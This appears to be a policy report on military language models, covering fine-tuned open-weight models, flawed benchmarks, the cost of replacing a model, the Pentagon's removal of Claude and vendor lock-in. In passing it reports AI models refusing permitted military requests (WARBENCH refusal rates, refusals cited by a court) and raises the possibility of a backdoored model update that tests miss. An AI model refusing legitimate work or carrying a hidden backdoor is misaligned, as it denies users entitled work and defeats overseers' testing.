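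The published standard errors allow a rough guess at the unpublished scores. If every answer is either right or wrong, a model with error rate *e* on *n* questions has a relative standard error of √((1 − *e*)/(*en*)). For GPT-5 on the 5,000 general questions, the paper gives 1.73%, which implies that *e* is about 40%. Allowing for half marks lowers the estimate, but not below about 20%. So both models seem to have lost between a fifth and two fifths of the marks on general military knowledge. On the cyber set, the same calculation gives GPT-5 an error rate of at most 4%, or about six wrong answers. The "39% more error" there could therefore be two or three extra mistakes.

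EdgeRunner 20B seems to have kept the general ability of gpt-oss-20b, the model it was trained from. FitzGerald and colleagues compared the two on six public tests, including school mathematics, graduate-level science and following instructions, each at three reasoning settings. Only one of the 18 comparisons showed a significant loss, in school mathematics at low reasoning, and chance alone would produce about one. But the paper does not give gpt-oss-20b's scores on the military tests, so readers cannot tell how much of EdgeRunner 20B's performance on them came from the 1.6 million training records and how much from the original model.

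The company also argues for small models because they are fast and don't need a network. The original gpt-oss-20b produced 95 tokens a second on a high-end MacBook Pro and 23 on a MacBook Air, which is still faster than most people read. GPT-5 produced 155 over the internet.

GPT-5 is no longer a demanding standard. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, and by May 2026 at least one defense vendor was offering GPT-5.5. Matching GPT-5 in late 2025 was impressive for a laptop model, but that result is little help in judging how such a model compares with the closed models on sale now.

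### Models for the Army, for France and for targeting

EdgeRunner AI's next military model, EdgeRunner-Camo, announced in August 2026, drew on questions soldiers had asked CamoGPT. The company and the Army's AI Integration Center analyzed 1.4 million CamoGPT conversations containing 17.7 million messages, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (2026), which wrongly describes CamoGPT as an older EdgeRunner model. They removed personal information and questions that were unrelated to military work or that the model could answer only with tools or retrieved documents.

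That comes to almost 13 messages per conversation, so many users evidently asked follow-up questions, which had been difficult for TRACLM. Real conversations should also be a better guide to what soldiers need than questions generated from manuals. But the last filter removed many of the requests a platform is meant to handle. For example, it would have removed a request to find every unit short of fuel pumps in an uploaded report.

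*EdgeRunner and U.S. Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center Collaborate*, an announcement from EdgeRunner AI, reports up to 37% fewer errors on six new Army benchmarks that the partners created for the project. The 37% figure is the best of the six results, and a cut of that size would lower a 20% error rate to 12.6%. The announcement names neither the base model nor the model used for comparison, and refers readers to a separate technical report for the methods and full results. A buyer would need both names to judge the figure, because a 37% improvement over an old base model might be smaller than the improvement from installing a new one.

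Developers outside the United States are making similar models. One is racineai's *Mistral-Military-24B*, a defense model that works primarily in French. Its developers continued training Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral, on about 4 billion tokens of openly available military text, roughly 50 times as much as was used to train TRACLM. They then merged the weights with those of Mistral's own chat version, aiming to combine military knowledge with the ability to hold a conversation, without repeating the chat training. The merging method, TIES, keeps each version's largest changes from the shared base and resolves conflicts where a weight rose in one version and fell in the other.

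In November 2024, Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 for uses such as planning military operations. It attracted attention for a bad example on Scale's website. A user asked which guided bombs an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while limiting collateral damage, and the answer listed several. Targeting and munitions experts told The Intercept that the answer was worthless. Planners choose the bomb and fuze based on the target, the effect they want and the people nearby, rather than starting from a list of bombs the aircraft can carry. Scale replied that the example was illustrative and did not represent what the deployed model would produce.

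Scale's defense is partly fair, since one advertisement is not a test. But the example shows that an answer can be relevant and full of correct terms yet useless to the person who has to act on it. A judge model whose reference answer was a list of suitable bombs might well have given it full marks.

### From test scores to staff work

In all three American projects with published results, the people who trained the model also helped create the tests. This matters less for TRACLM, because Ruiz and Sell were not selling anything and reported a rival's better score. EdgeRunner AI has a commercial interest, and it wrote the questions for three of its four test sets using an adapted version of the software that wrote its training data. The company removed exact and near duplicates, but differently worded questions about the same paragraph could easily remain, and EdgeRunner 20B had been trained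 on that style of answer while GPT-5 had not. On the cyber set, the only one a person wrote from scratch, EdgeRunner 20B never significantly beat GPT-5, although the set is too small to prove much.

Generating questions from documents is common because it takes little work. *SALUTE* (2026), a defense benchmark, also has a language model write questions from passages of defense news and then answer them from the same text. This method can also introduce errors. In the U.S. Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, a doctrine official describes a test question that an AI tool had based on an outdated manual. The person preparing the test noticed the error only because they were an expert on the subject.

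A bigger problem is that these tests mostly measure recall. A staff officer on a platform such as CamoGPT can give the model the current manual, and then it matters more whether the model interprets the text accurately, identifies missing information and keeps to the facts provided. MilBench did not test retrieval, and EdgeRunner 20B and GPT-5 both answered without reference documents. Retrieval might shrink any advantage from fine-tuning, since a general model could look up the same doctrine. An operator can also replace an outdated manual in the document store in minutes, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps the old version in its weights until someone retrains it. Fine-tuning should help more with jargon, and on laptops with little memory to spare for long documents.

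*Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes a more realistic test, in which three faculty panels gave four AI systems the oral examination that senior officers take at the end of their course. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all passed without seeing the core course materials. The unscripted discussion also revealed differences that general benchmarks had not shown, and one system did significantly better than the rest. But all four are closed commercial systems, so the exam provides no direct evidence about open-weight models. For those, the artillery brigade's trial of CamoGPT, despite its limits, is closer to real staff work than any of the benchmarks.

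The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the officials who buy military AI should set the performance standards it has to meet. That would deal with the conflict of interest, but it would improve the tests only if those officials asked for tasks like the ones staff do, with real documents and experts to mark the results.

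Even a real advantage from fine-tuning may not last, because developers have to repeat the work for each new base model, as Ruiz and Sell did twice. EdgeRunner AI has replaced its models quickly. In July 2025 its platform ran a model called EdgeRunner-Tactical-24B, according to Military Embedded Systems' *AI assistant for warfighters is now in beta for military users* (2025). EdgeRunner 20B followed three months later, and EdgeRunner-Camo ten months after that. The computing is affordable, but someone also has to repeat the tests for each version. Until the new version is ready, users must choose between an older fine-tuned model and a newer general-purpose one. The Llama 3 result suggests that the general-purpose model will sometimes be better.

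### The gap between open and closed models

The most recent comparison on military tasks is *WARBENCH* (March 2026), a benchmark of 136 decision-making scenarios covering tactics and the law of armed conflict. The table gives its two percentage scores, CS and CIR, for all nine models.

| Model | Type | CS | CIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed, US | 92.0 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Closed, US | 88.5 | 84.1 |
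| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed, US | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Large open-weight, China | 82.2 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Large open-weight, China | 79.0 | 75.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Large open-weight, US | 75.6 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Small open-weight, China | 38.5 | 30.2 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Small open-weight, US | 35.0 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Small open-weight, US | 31.0 | 25.4 |

The best open-weight model scored about 10 points below the best closed one on CS and 12 below on CIR, but only 3 to 4 points below the weakest closed one. Among the three large open-weight models, the best Chinese one led the only American one, Llama 4 Maverick, by 7 to 8 points. This probably overstates the American disadvantage, because Llama 4 Maverick dates from April 2025 and was by far the oldest of the three, and *WARBENCH* did not include OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model or Nvidia's Nemotron 3. Developers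 of both open and closed models have released newer ones since March, so the ranking is a better guide to the size of the gap than to which model to buy.

Size made a far greater difference than openness. The two Qwen3.5 models share a developer and a generation, but the one with 397 billion weights scored 40 points higher on CS than the one with 4 billion. A military that can afford a server full of processors loses relatively little performance by choosing open weights, while a soldier whose device can run only a 4-billion-weight model loses a lot. *WARBENCH* tested no models between these two sizes, a range that includes EdgeRunner 20B and Llama 3.3 70B.

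No model did well in every setting. Their decisions were adequate in conventional battles between similar forces but much worse in cities, in mountains or when one side was far stronger. No model fully complied with the law of armed conflict. The closed models refused 8% to 18% of the prompts, compared with 3% to 5% for the large open-weight models.

At least one vendor uses open-weight models as a fallback. Legion Intelligence's Centurion III, a laptop-class system for small teams, uses GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro while connected and switches automatically to an open-weight model when it loses its connection, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Legion Intelligence unveils agentic AI platform and laptop-class edge system* (2026). It supports Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and gpt-oss-20b as local models, all from American companies.

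## How hard is it to replace the model inside a military system?

Legion's laptop system switches to another model as soon as it loses its connection. The Pentagon announced in early October 2026 that it had finished removing Anthropic's Claude, more than seven months after Hegseth's order of February 27. Legion had done most of the work before any switch, by choosing its local models and presumably testing its software with each of them. The Pentagon had to do that work against a deadline, on systems built around a single model.

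### What carries over and what operators must redo

Suppose the maintenance officer's platform changes models. The files, access rights, saved chats and logs stay where they are. So does the searchable index of passages, as long as the platform keeps the same embedding model. The interface looks the same too. Other parts depend on the model:

| Part | What the operators have to do |
| --- | --- |
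| Chat template | Install the new model's own template |
| Tool calls | Match the software that reads tool requests to the new model's format |
| Prompts | Rewrite instructions that made up for the old model's weaknesses |
| Filters | Adjust them to the new model's wording and refusals |
| Fine-tuning | Repeat it on the new base model |
| Test suite | Keep the questions, but rerun all of them |
| Authorization | Submit the changed system for security review |
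| Users' habits | Teach people where the new model goes wrong |

Developers train their models to request tools in different formats, and the serving engine needs the right parser for each. With the wrong parser, the request appears as odd-looking text on the officer's screen and the search never runs, a failure that is easy to misread.

Prompts usually fail less visibly. A team might have written the instruction to answer only from the retrieved passages three times because the old model kept adding facts. Given the same prompt, a more literal model could leave out any unit whose shortage the report only implies. Other software may also depend on the old model's output format. A script that reads one unit per line will break if the new model writes a table, even if the answer is correct.

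A model that is better on average can still be worse at a particular job. In Ruiz and Sell's tests, the newer Llama 3 8B Instruct beat Mistral 7B Instruct on the Army exam but did almost 16 points worse at judging whether one sentence follows another. A platform that relied on that skill would have become worse after switching from Mistral to Llama.

Agents are more fragile than chats because they carry out many steps, and one mistake can spoil the rest. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each of which has to succeed. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 82% of the tasks, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes only 60%. A chat user might never notice that three-point drop per step, but it lowers the agent's completion rate by 22 points. Real agents can sometimes correct their own errors, so the loss may be smaller, but a team has to test the whole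 chain to find out.

Detecting small drops in accuracy takes many test cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 85%, at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs nearly 700 cases per model. It can use fewer if both models answer the same questions. With 50 cases, it would catch a broken tool call but would probably miss a drop that small.

### A simple cost model

The cost of a replacement has a fixed part, *F*, for integration and authorization, and a part that grows with the number of workflows. A workflow here means a task that someone has set up with its own prompts, tools or checks, such as a weekly parts report. If each one costs *w* to rewrite and retest, then *n* workflows give a total of

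*C* = *F* + *n* × *w*.

The figures below are invented and count person-days of work. They compare a small platform with 5 workflows and a large one with 200.

| Item | 5 workflows | 200 workflows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing the model's name in the gateway | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Template, tool calls, filters and load tests | 20 | 20 |
| Security testing and authorization | 120 | 120 |
| Rewriting prompts, 1 day per workflow | 5 | 200 |
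| Retesting, 2 days per workflow | 10 | 400 |
| Total | 155.5 | 740.5 |

The gateway change may be just one line in a settings file, and here it makes up 0.3% of the small platform's total and less than 0.1% of the large one's. The fixed part is larger than the rewriting and retesting combined until the platform has about 47 workflows. In two days of retesting, an expert who spends five minutes on each answer could mark about 190, too few to detect the five-point fall reliably.

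The balance between the two parts affects which remedies help. If officials have already authorized the new model, the small platform saves 77% of its costs, but the large one saves only 16%. The large platform would save 27% by automating half of its retesting. The calculation leaves out the time spent waiting for approval, the cost of running two models side by side, and the work that people can't do in the meantime.

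Upgrading to a new model from the same supplier requires much of the same work as switching suppliers. The developer of a language model trains a new model to replace the old one rather than patching it like ordinary software. In the Claude case, cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new version before approving it for operational use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A team that upgrades its platform's model twice a year therefore gets regular practice at replacement, though the new model usually behaves more like the old one than a competitor's would.

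### The dispute over limits on Claude's use

In its account of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California says the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through partners' platforms since March 2025. The usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

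In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. The company was also concerned that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon replied that the uses Anthropic feared were already illegal, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

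Dependence on a single supplier made the argument more urgent. Claude was the only model authorized for classified settings when US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic then asked Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude on classified networks, whether the operation had used its model, an inquiry Anthropic called routine. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reported that Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, worried that the software might go down or refuse a request during the next operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to its model's use in the Maduro operation.

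The Pentagon had a reasonable case for not wanting to need a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation. Michael stated in the litigation that Anthropic's leaders once suggested the Pentagon call them in real time to request an exception. But only the contract would have required such a call. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the policy or shutting down a model already in use.

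On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

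Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, Michael was on the phone offering a deal as Hegseth announced the designation, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). The source said the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location, web browsing and financial data bought from data brokers. If that is right, the disagreement over surveillance was about a practical use, not only about who should have the final say.

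### The designation and the 180-day order

| Date in 2026 | Step |
| --- | --- |
| February 27 | President Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces the designation and a six-month handover |
| March 3 | Hegseth signs the formal determinations |
| March 4 | Anthropic receives the letter |
| March 5 or 6 | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders removal within 180 days |
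| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| March 26 | The California court temporarily blocks the measures before it |
| April 8 | The Washington court declines to suspend the other designation |
| August 27 | Anthropic wins in California |
| September 25 | Anthropic loses in Washington |
| Early October | The Pentagon announces that it has stopped using Anthropic's products |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

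News reports give several dates for the designation, mostly because they count different steps. Some use Hegseth's post of February 27. The April order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) uses March 3, when he made the formal determination. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says*, gives March 5. CBS News also implies March 5 and dates the removal memo to March 6, but the California court dates the memo to March 5. The deadline therefore fell on August 27, counting six months from Hegseth's post, or on September 1 or 2, counting 180 days from the memo.

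The memo covered all Pentagon systems and networks, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defense, and gave contractors the same 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work. Only the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant an exemption. She would consider one only for mission-critical work that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative, and the applying office had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, CBS News reported.

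Hegseth's post had prohibited anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but the formal designation was narrower. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon, according to The Straits Times. Smaller firms were more cautious. Ten defense companies backed by the investor J2 Ventures stopped using Claude for defense work and began replacing it within days, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

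### Two courts and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She also found that the designation she reviewed violated the statute it was made under, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary".

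She has strong evidence that the security rationale was a pretext. The government's whole explanation was a four-page memo by Michael, dated March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the result. On March 4, the day after the designation became formal, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". The government was also discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model in sensitive work.

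The government's account of the danger changed as well. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in future updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. Lin wrote that the record did not explain why the Pentagon's own tests of each new model would fail to catch this. Testing may well miss a carefully hidden backdoor, but that is also true of other developers' models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

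The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The statute in this case refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to decline certain tasks counts as manipulating its design, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The judges in the majority didn't doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant, because the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press report in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

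By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. One refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial model, not Claude Gov.

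The two rulings are compatible on the statutes because only one of the laws requires an adversary. They conflict on the constitutional claims, which Lin accepted and the D.C. Circuit rejected. The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more for contractors because the designation it upheld still lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the designation as an active requirement.

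The case is ongoing. On October 13, Anthropic petitioned the full court for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the petition on November 18, arguing that the case raises no question of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

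The migration continued despite this. The California injunction of March 26 explicitly allowed the Pentagon to move to other AI providers by lawful means, and the other designation stayed in force throughout.

### How hard the migration was

People close to the work disagreed about its difficulty from the start:

| When | Who | Account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early March | A source close to Palantir | Swapping models is "simple" |
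| Early March | A source familiar with Maven | Palantir must replace Claude and rebuild parts of its software |
| During the phase-out | An IT contractor | Recertifying systems could take months |
| During the phase-out | Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security | Certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months |
| September 10 | Emil Michael | About 90% has moved, and Maven moved "months ago" |
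| Early October | The BBC's sources | The Pentagon was still using Claude the week before |

The source close to Palantir quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* was talking about removing one model and installing another, which corresponds to the gateway line in the cost model and perhaps some of the integration work. According to the same article, a replacement also has to pass security reviews, and each integration needs separate attention. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months".

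Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for analyzing intelligence and selecting targets, was the hardest known case. It used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. Some of the workflows may have been ordinary code that would run without Claude. But the prompts would have needed checking against the new models, and one source expected Palantir to rebuild parts of the software.

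A later Reuters report in Military Times best describes how the change affected users. Some staff went back to tools such as Excel to search large datasets. Developers complained that they would lose the agents they had built to sift through data. Others were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to create workflows, which increased *n* in the cost model as the deadline approached. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay in the hope of a settlement.

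Michael gives a much more positive account in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He said the department would finish the move by the end of September, and that people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster than ChatGPT or Claude. A contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither offered test results. Michael was defending his own policy, and many who stressed the difficulty opposed the removal or preferred Claude.

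Differences between platforms also distort comparisons between models. One official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. But the official attributed the gap to GenAI.mil's lack of agents and programming access, which would slow down work with any model.

A Pentagon spokesperson then told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, TVN24's Polish report of the BBC's story, cites BBC sources who said that the Pentagon had still been using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence the week before, and that the model had also supported operations against Iran. One source said staff had used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos models, throughout the dispute.

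The BBC's sources also described Claude as part of Maven, which seems to contradict Michael, but TVN24's report doesn't say when Claude was used this way. Maven could have moved off Claude by the summer while analysts elsewhere kept using it, which would fit Michael's statement that about 10% of the work remained. Palantir may instead have changed Maven's main model and left Claude in some less visible workflows, and the evidence doesn't show which happened.

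The Pentagon finished about a month after the 180-day deadline. The BBC found no explanation for the delay, though exemptions may account for it. Still, seven months is well short of the 12 to 18 that Saunders thought possible for a single system. The defense secretary personally backed the removal, and several large companies were eager to supply a replacement, so an ordinary program office might well need longer. Completing the removal also doesn't mean that every workflow works as well as before. Some may have disappeared, and others may contain errors that nobody has noticed yet.

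Kahn worried about such errors. People who had used Claude for months knew which answers needed a second look, and they might check the new model for Claude's mistakes and miss the different ones it made. She described the version of Claude the military had at the time as closer to a chatbot than to an autonomous agent. If so, the Pentagon changed models when doing so was relatively easy. Replacing a model that runs long chains of actions would take more testing, for the reason the ten-step example shows.

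### What downloaded weights would have changed

Claude was a closed model, but the deployed copies, like a downloaded file, didn't change by themselves, and Anthropic could not access them. The company's leverage came from the contract and from the Pentagon's need for future models. With an open-weight model of similar quality, the Pentagon would not have had to negotiate over the two restrictions unless the license contained them. It could also have fine-tuned the model to refuse fewer requests.

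Open weights would have removed the supplier's leverage but done little to reduce the work of replacing the model. The Pentagon ordered the removal and set the deadline, while Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a handover. If Maven had run on a downloaded model and Hegseth had banned that model's developer, Palantir would have had the same prompts to rewrite and the same workflows to retest. With open weights, the Pentagon could have kept the old model running for as long as the work took, but it already had that option with Claude for six months and chose to end it.

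Open weights would not necessarily have prevented the designation either. The D.C. Circuit's majority objected to restrictions that a developer trains into a model, and the open-weight models in *WARBENCH* also refused some requests. Open weights would reduce the worry about future updates, since nobody has to install a new version, but a military that wanted to keep up with the best models would still depend on someone to train them.

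Michael's remedy was to sign up several suppliers. Having a second model already authorized reduces the work that every switch requires, but it reduces the additional work for each workflow only if people have already tested that workflow on the second model. To switch as quickly as Legion's laptops do, the Pentagon would have to keep its important workflows working on at least two models and repeat the tests whenever one of those models changed.

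## Do open weights free the buyer from lock-in?

Keeping important workflows ready for two models costs money every time one of them changes, and many offices will skip it. Their supplier then knows they can't easily leave, and can raise its price or insist on its own terms. A CSIS paper makes the most developed argument that open weights weaken this leverage, treating a language model as military equipment that someone has to maintain.

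### The argument from competitive maintenance

A helicopter's manufacturer often keeps its technical data, the drawings and specifications that a mechanic needs to repair or replace a part. Other firms then can't bid for the work, and the military pays more for it. The armed services have responded by demanding the data when they buy, along with modular designs that let them replace one part without redesigning the rest. CSIS applies the same reasoning to AI:

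1. A model in military use needs retuning as its operating environment changes.
2. A firm needs the weights to retune a model properly or to diagnose its faults.
3. Developers of closed models are unlikely to hand their weights to other firms, whereas anyone can download those of an open model.
4. With an open model, several firms can therefore compete to maintain the system, which should lower the cost and make the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them.

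The paper's main example is the Future Long-Range Assault Aircraft, an Army program worth nearly $70 billion. According to CSIS, the Army chose a vendor that offered full access to the technical data and rejected a bid $3.6 billion lower, because that bid did not fully meet the modularity requirements.

The example fits the argument less well than it first appears to, and it supports modular design more directly than it supports open weights. Sikorsky, the losing bidder, protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which denied the protest in *Sikorsky Aircraft Corporation* (2023). A passage of the decision reproduced in Inside Defense's *GAO* shows that Sikorsky's model of the aircraft's architecture lacked the detail the Army needed to judge whether the design was modular. In an AI system, the closest equivalent to that detail is a description of the gateway and the data formats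 around the model. The Army had rated Sikorsky's proposal technically unacceptable, so the $3.6 billion is not a good measure of what the Army would pay for maintenance data.

### What a maintainer can do with the weights

With the same software and settings, a downloaded model will answer a question in 2030 much as it does today. Units reorganize and manuals change, but operators can handle many of these changes by updating the document store, without retuning the model. CSIS also points out that the performance of closed models has drifted over time. A fixed file avoids that drift, so it needs less maintenance to keep its performance steady.

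Weights also differ from technical data such as drawings. A drawing explains a part that someone still has to make. Weights are more like the part itself. Anyone can copy them perfectly at almost no cost, but they explain very little. Whether a new maintainer can work from the weights alone depends on the job.

| Job | Are the weights enough? |
| --- | --- |
| Move the model to other hardware, or quantize it | Yes, with the code that runs it |
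| Teach it new jargon or a new answer format | Yes, with new examples |
| Correct a bad habit | Usually, with new examples and tests for side effects |
| Find out where the habit came from | Rarely, without the training data |
| Repeat an earlier firm's fine-tuning on a new base model | No, it takes that firm's examples |
| Train a successor from scratch | No, it takes data, code and a very large computing budget |

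When the Army's TRACLM model named OpenAI as its creator, Ruiz and Sell could trace the error to their general training pairs because they had those pairs. A contractor with only the weights could have trained the model to give a different answer, but could only have guessed at what caused the error and how else the same data had affected the model.

Some developers now publish much more than weights. Reflection AI, an American startup, released its first model, Beam, in October 2026. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) lists several quantized versions, code templates for fine-tuning, configurations for popular serving engines, and tools that measure how a customization changes the model's abilities and safeguards. Those tools are especially useful to a maintainer who didn't train the model. Deutscher's list doesn't include the training data.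 Lacking that data may not matter much for everyday retuning, but it does matter for diagnosing problems and building a replacement.

CSIS expects vendors to tune open models for proprietary applications, and a bigger gap in its argument is that a vendor may be free to keep its tuned version to itself. Only that vendor would then hold the weights the Pentagon uses, even though anyone could download the base model. To let a rival take over, the contract has to give the government the tuned weights, the fine-tuning examples and the test suite. EdgeRunner-Camo is better placed than most models here, since its developers describe it as open-weight and some of its training material came from the Army's own platform.

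Some firms could compete for the work, since they have already adapted models they didn't build. Nvidia said that partners including CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Salesforce had raised accuracy by up to 60% by retraining its earlier Nemotron models on their own data, according to Infobae's *Nvidia lanzará en 2027 Nemotron 4, una IA de código abierto* (2026). In defense, EdgeRunner AI retuned an OpenAI model and Scale AI retuned one of Meta's. The argument also depends on a second firm taking over from the first at a lower price, and CSIS gives no example of that in AI. It calls its evidence preliminary and asks the Pentagon to collect data on where it uses open models and how they affect costs.

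### How dependence returns around the model

If switching costs *S* and the buyer needs a system for another *T* years, leaving saves money only when the yearly saving is more than *S*/*T*. Lock-in therefore lets the supplier overcharge by up to *S*/*T* a year. In the earlier cost model, the large platform needed 740.5 person-days to change models. If each day cost $1,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, and three years were left, the supplier could overcharge by about $247,000 a year before the buyer gained by leaving.

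Open weights help most when the buyer is unhappy with the firm that runs the model, not with the model. Another firm can run the same file, so the buyer avoids most of the 600 days of rewriting and retesting. About 140 days remain, mainly for security testing and authorization, and the possible overcharge falls to about $47,000 a year. The buyer would still need to do some retesting, because the new firm might quantize the model differently. A closed model offers part of this advantage if its developer licenses it to several clouds, but the developer decides which ones.

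That saving assumes that the buyer can move its workflows to the new firm's platform. Soldiers reach every model in the Army's Enterprise LLM Workspace, including the open ones, through Ask Sage. Users get 30 days free, after which their organizations need token-based subscriptions. The U.S. Army awarded the company a contract with a $49 million ceiling and a five-year ordering period. The ceiling limits what the Army can order but does not commit it to spending that much. The contract alone therefore does not lock the Army in, but five years of prompts, datasets and habits built up in one company's software might. The Army did keep some control over hosting because the workspace runs in its own cloud environment, cArmy.

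Palantir's engine for Nvidia's Nemotron models, launched in June 2026, ties an open model more closely to a platform. It collects records of how people use a model and trains the model further on them, so that the model improves with use. Edwards (2026) reports in *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* that the engine combines Nvidia's models, chips and software with four Palantir products. One of these, Ontology, represents an organization's data as objects and links, such as a truck, the unit that owns it and the parts it needs.

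Palantir promises customers control over their data and models, data portability, and the right to have data erased. An agency could use these protections to leave with its files, but it would be harder to take the links and permissions that make the files useful, or the process that keeps improving the model. An agency considering the engine should ask whether "data portability" covers the usage records and the tuned weights, and in what format it would receive them.

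GenAI.mil has the opposite problem. The official who got more done with Claude at home complained to Vincent that the site has no API, the interface other programs use to send requests to a model, and that it couldn't work inside an email inbox. The official also said that users can't build agents there, which conflicts with the Pentagon's figures of hundreds of thousands of agents on the site. Perhaps the official meant agents that work across other software. Without an API, offices have to build their tools inside each assistant's workspace, where they are hard to move. But offices that can't connect their own systems to GenAI.mil will also have fewer systems to repair if the Pentagon replaces it. CamoGPT lets users' programs send it requests, which makes it more useful and makes it easier to keep workflow code outside the platform.

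Buyers can also depend on cloud providers and chips. The best new open models are much larger than the Llama model that CamoGPT ran. Beam has 501 billion weights but uses only 23 billion of them for each token, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*. This makes it fast, but different tokens need different weights, so all of them normally have to stay in memory. At 4 bits each, they need about 250 gigabytes, compared with 35 for Llama 3.3 70B. Meta's newest open model has 816 billion weights and needs about 408 gigabytes. A server with four 80-gigabyte processors, enough for CamoGPT's Llama and 50 conversations, could hold Beam with some room to spare but not Meta's model. An office that can't buy a larger server has to rent one from a cloud provider, and few providers can host secret data.

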